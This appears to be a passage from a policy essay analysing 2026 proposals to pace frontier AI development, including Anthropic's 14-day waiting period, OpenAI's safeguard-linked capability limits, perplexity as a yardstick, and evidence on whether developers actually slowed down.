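According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also opposed using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and wanted companies that complied to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz supported both positions, but argued that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself.

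The waiting period is the plan's most specific restriction. Amodei suggested an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could increase substantially. Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

The delay will usually be shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research *r* times as fast as the previous one. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new model, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days. The table shows the loss, assuming the next model takes longer than *w* days to build.

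| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait therefore delays research only slightly while AI contributes modestly to it, and more as AI takes over the work, which is sensible for a rule against runaway self-improvement. But even with a very fast model, the wait delays research by no more than its own length.

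Anthropic's version would add little time by comparison. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagined six more generations of Claude before humans lost control, and calculated that six waits would add 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. If each model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic's rule would add only 42 days, and a 90-day legal wait about nine months. That is still less than the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September, although an agency could lengthen the wait.

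Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. They disagree partly about how dangerous Anthropic's own work is. Stopping helps if Anthropic is likely to cause the catastrophe, even if a competitor takes its place later, but it could make matters worse if Anthropic's competitors are much more dangerous.

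Evaluators would also have trouble enforcing the 14-day wait. Anthropic may use the new model for safety and security work during that time, but safety and capability research overlap. Pachocki's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It advanced alignment and was also key to building the first AI assistants. Evaluators would have to decide which experiments counted as safety work, and might need to track the results to make sure nobody used them to improve the next model.

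### A yardstick for slowing down

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they wanted developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI could exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

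Such limits require a measure of ability, and Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. If it gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and its perplexity is the inverse, 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers can calculate it on any text the model has not seen, without writing new exam questions.

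Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, criticized the proposed limit on perplexity on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Pachocki's essay supports the first point, because it describes how OpenAI used later training to bring out reasoning abilities in models that had already learned to predict text. If a limit covered only the prediction stage, developers could still race to improve their models through later training.

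Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI on better measures. This is a modest case of rivals sharing information that could help them slow down. A useful measure would probably combine text prediction with tests of research, hacking and other dangerous abilities. Outsiders would have to run those tests on a developer's strongest internal models, because a limit on only public models would leave the developer free to keep building in private.

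### Had anyone slowed down?

Measurements available by December showed that AI development had sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used figures published by OpenAI to study pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text. Its *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on November 5 that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

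Both findings rule out a long slowdown over 2026 at the company, but they can't show whether it began to slow after September, because METR's period starts months before the essays and ABC News reported a comparison with the previous year. The loss figures also measure only how well one company's models predict that company's own code, so they can't be converted directly into a gain in other abilities.

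OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the July break-in, and in August it said it would slow Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. It then released Astra on September 3. The delay did not become a lasting change of pace, though even a short delay can be worthwhile if engineers use it to fix a dangerous fault.

Anthropic went further in November. It postponed pretraining of its next model from that month until at least January and moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better protection against misuse. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic might extend it.

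If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. Anthropic took this step without waiting for OpenAI or China to match it, which counts against the view that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. But Amodei described the measures as experiments, and engineers can still improve an existing model in other ways while the next pretraining run is delayed.

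The New York legislator Alex Bores said that OpenAI had also tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can support a federal rule and oppose a state one without contradicting itself, but such audits are similar to the independent checks that Pachocki wanted. Lobbying records may be a better guide to a developer's intentions than its essays. Industry support for voluntary action is easier to find. Fortune reported in October that companies were signing Trump's voluntary safety pact, and Amodei said that a White House accord had recommended steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators.

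The proposals would loosen different parts of the system, and each one depends on information that companies or governments might want to hide.

| Proposal | What it would weaken | What somebody would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Developers' fear that rivals are secretly racing | That the evaluators see all important training and internal use |
| Waiting period | The link from deployment to the developer race, when developers use their own models | Which research used the new model |
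| Limits tied to safeguards | The developer race, and its pressure on deployment | The abilities of internal models, on tests that are hard to game |
| Tighter chip controls | American developers' fear of losing their lead, though perhaps at the cost of worse rivalry | Where the chips go and who uses them |
| US–China incident channel | The link from the developer race to rivalry | What caused an incident, and whether anyone ordered it |
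| Manchester Compact | Mistrust between states about AI risks | That governments and companies disclose risks and incidents |

A binding American law would do more than the evaluators or the hotline because it could slow every leading American developer at once. As the toy model illustrates, restraining the developer race can also lower the other two pressures, so the law might ease rivalry and hasty deployment even if it mentioned neither. But if Chinese developers kept advancing, the fear that Bessent expressed could grow until Congress repealed the limit or an agency stopped enforcing it.

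An agreement with China would protect the limit, but it would take longer and need more intrusive verification. The United States could start with a limited slowdown that gives up only part of its lead while the two governments work out how to inspect large training projects. But open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public ones, so even a short pause could end the American lead.

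Anthropic's training delay will be an early test of how durable voluntary restraint is. If a rival releases a much stronger model before the delay ends in January, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping to its schedule and catching up. Its outside evaluators can report which it chose and, if they have enough access, whether it used the extra weeks to make its next model safer.
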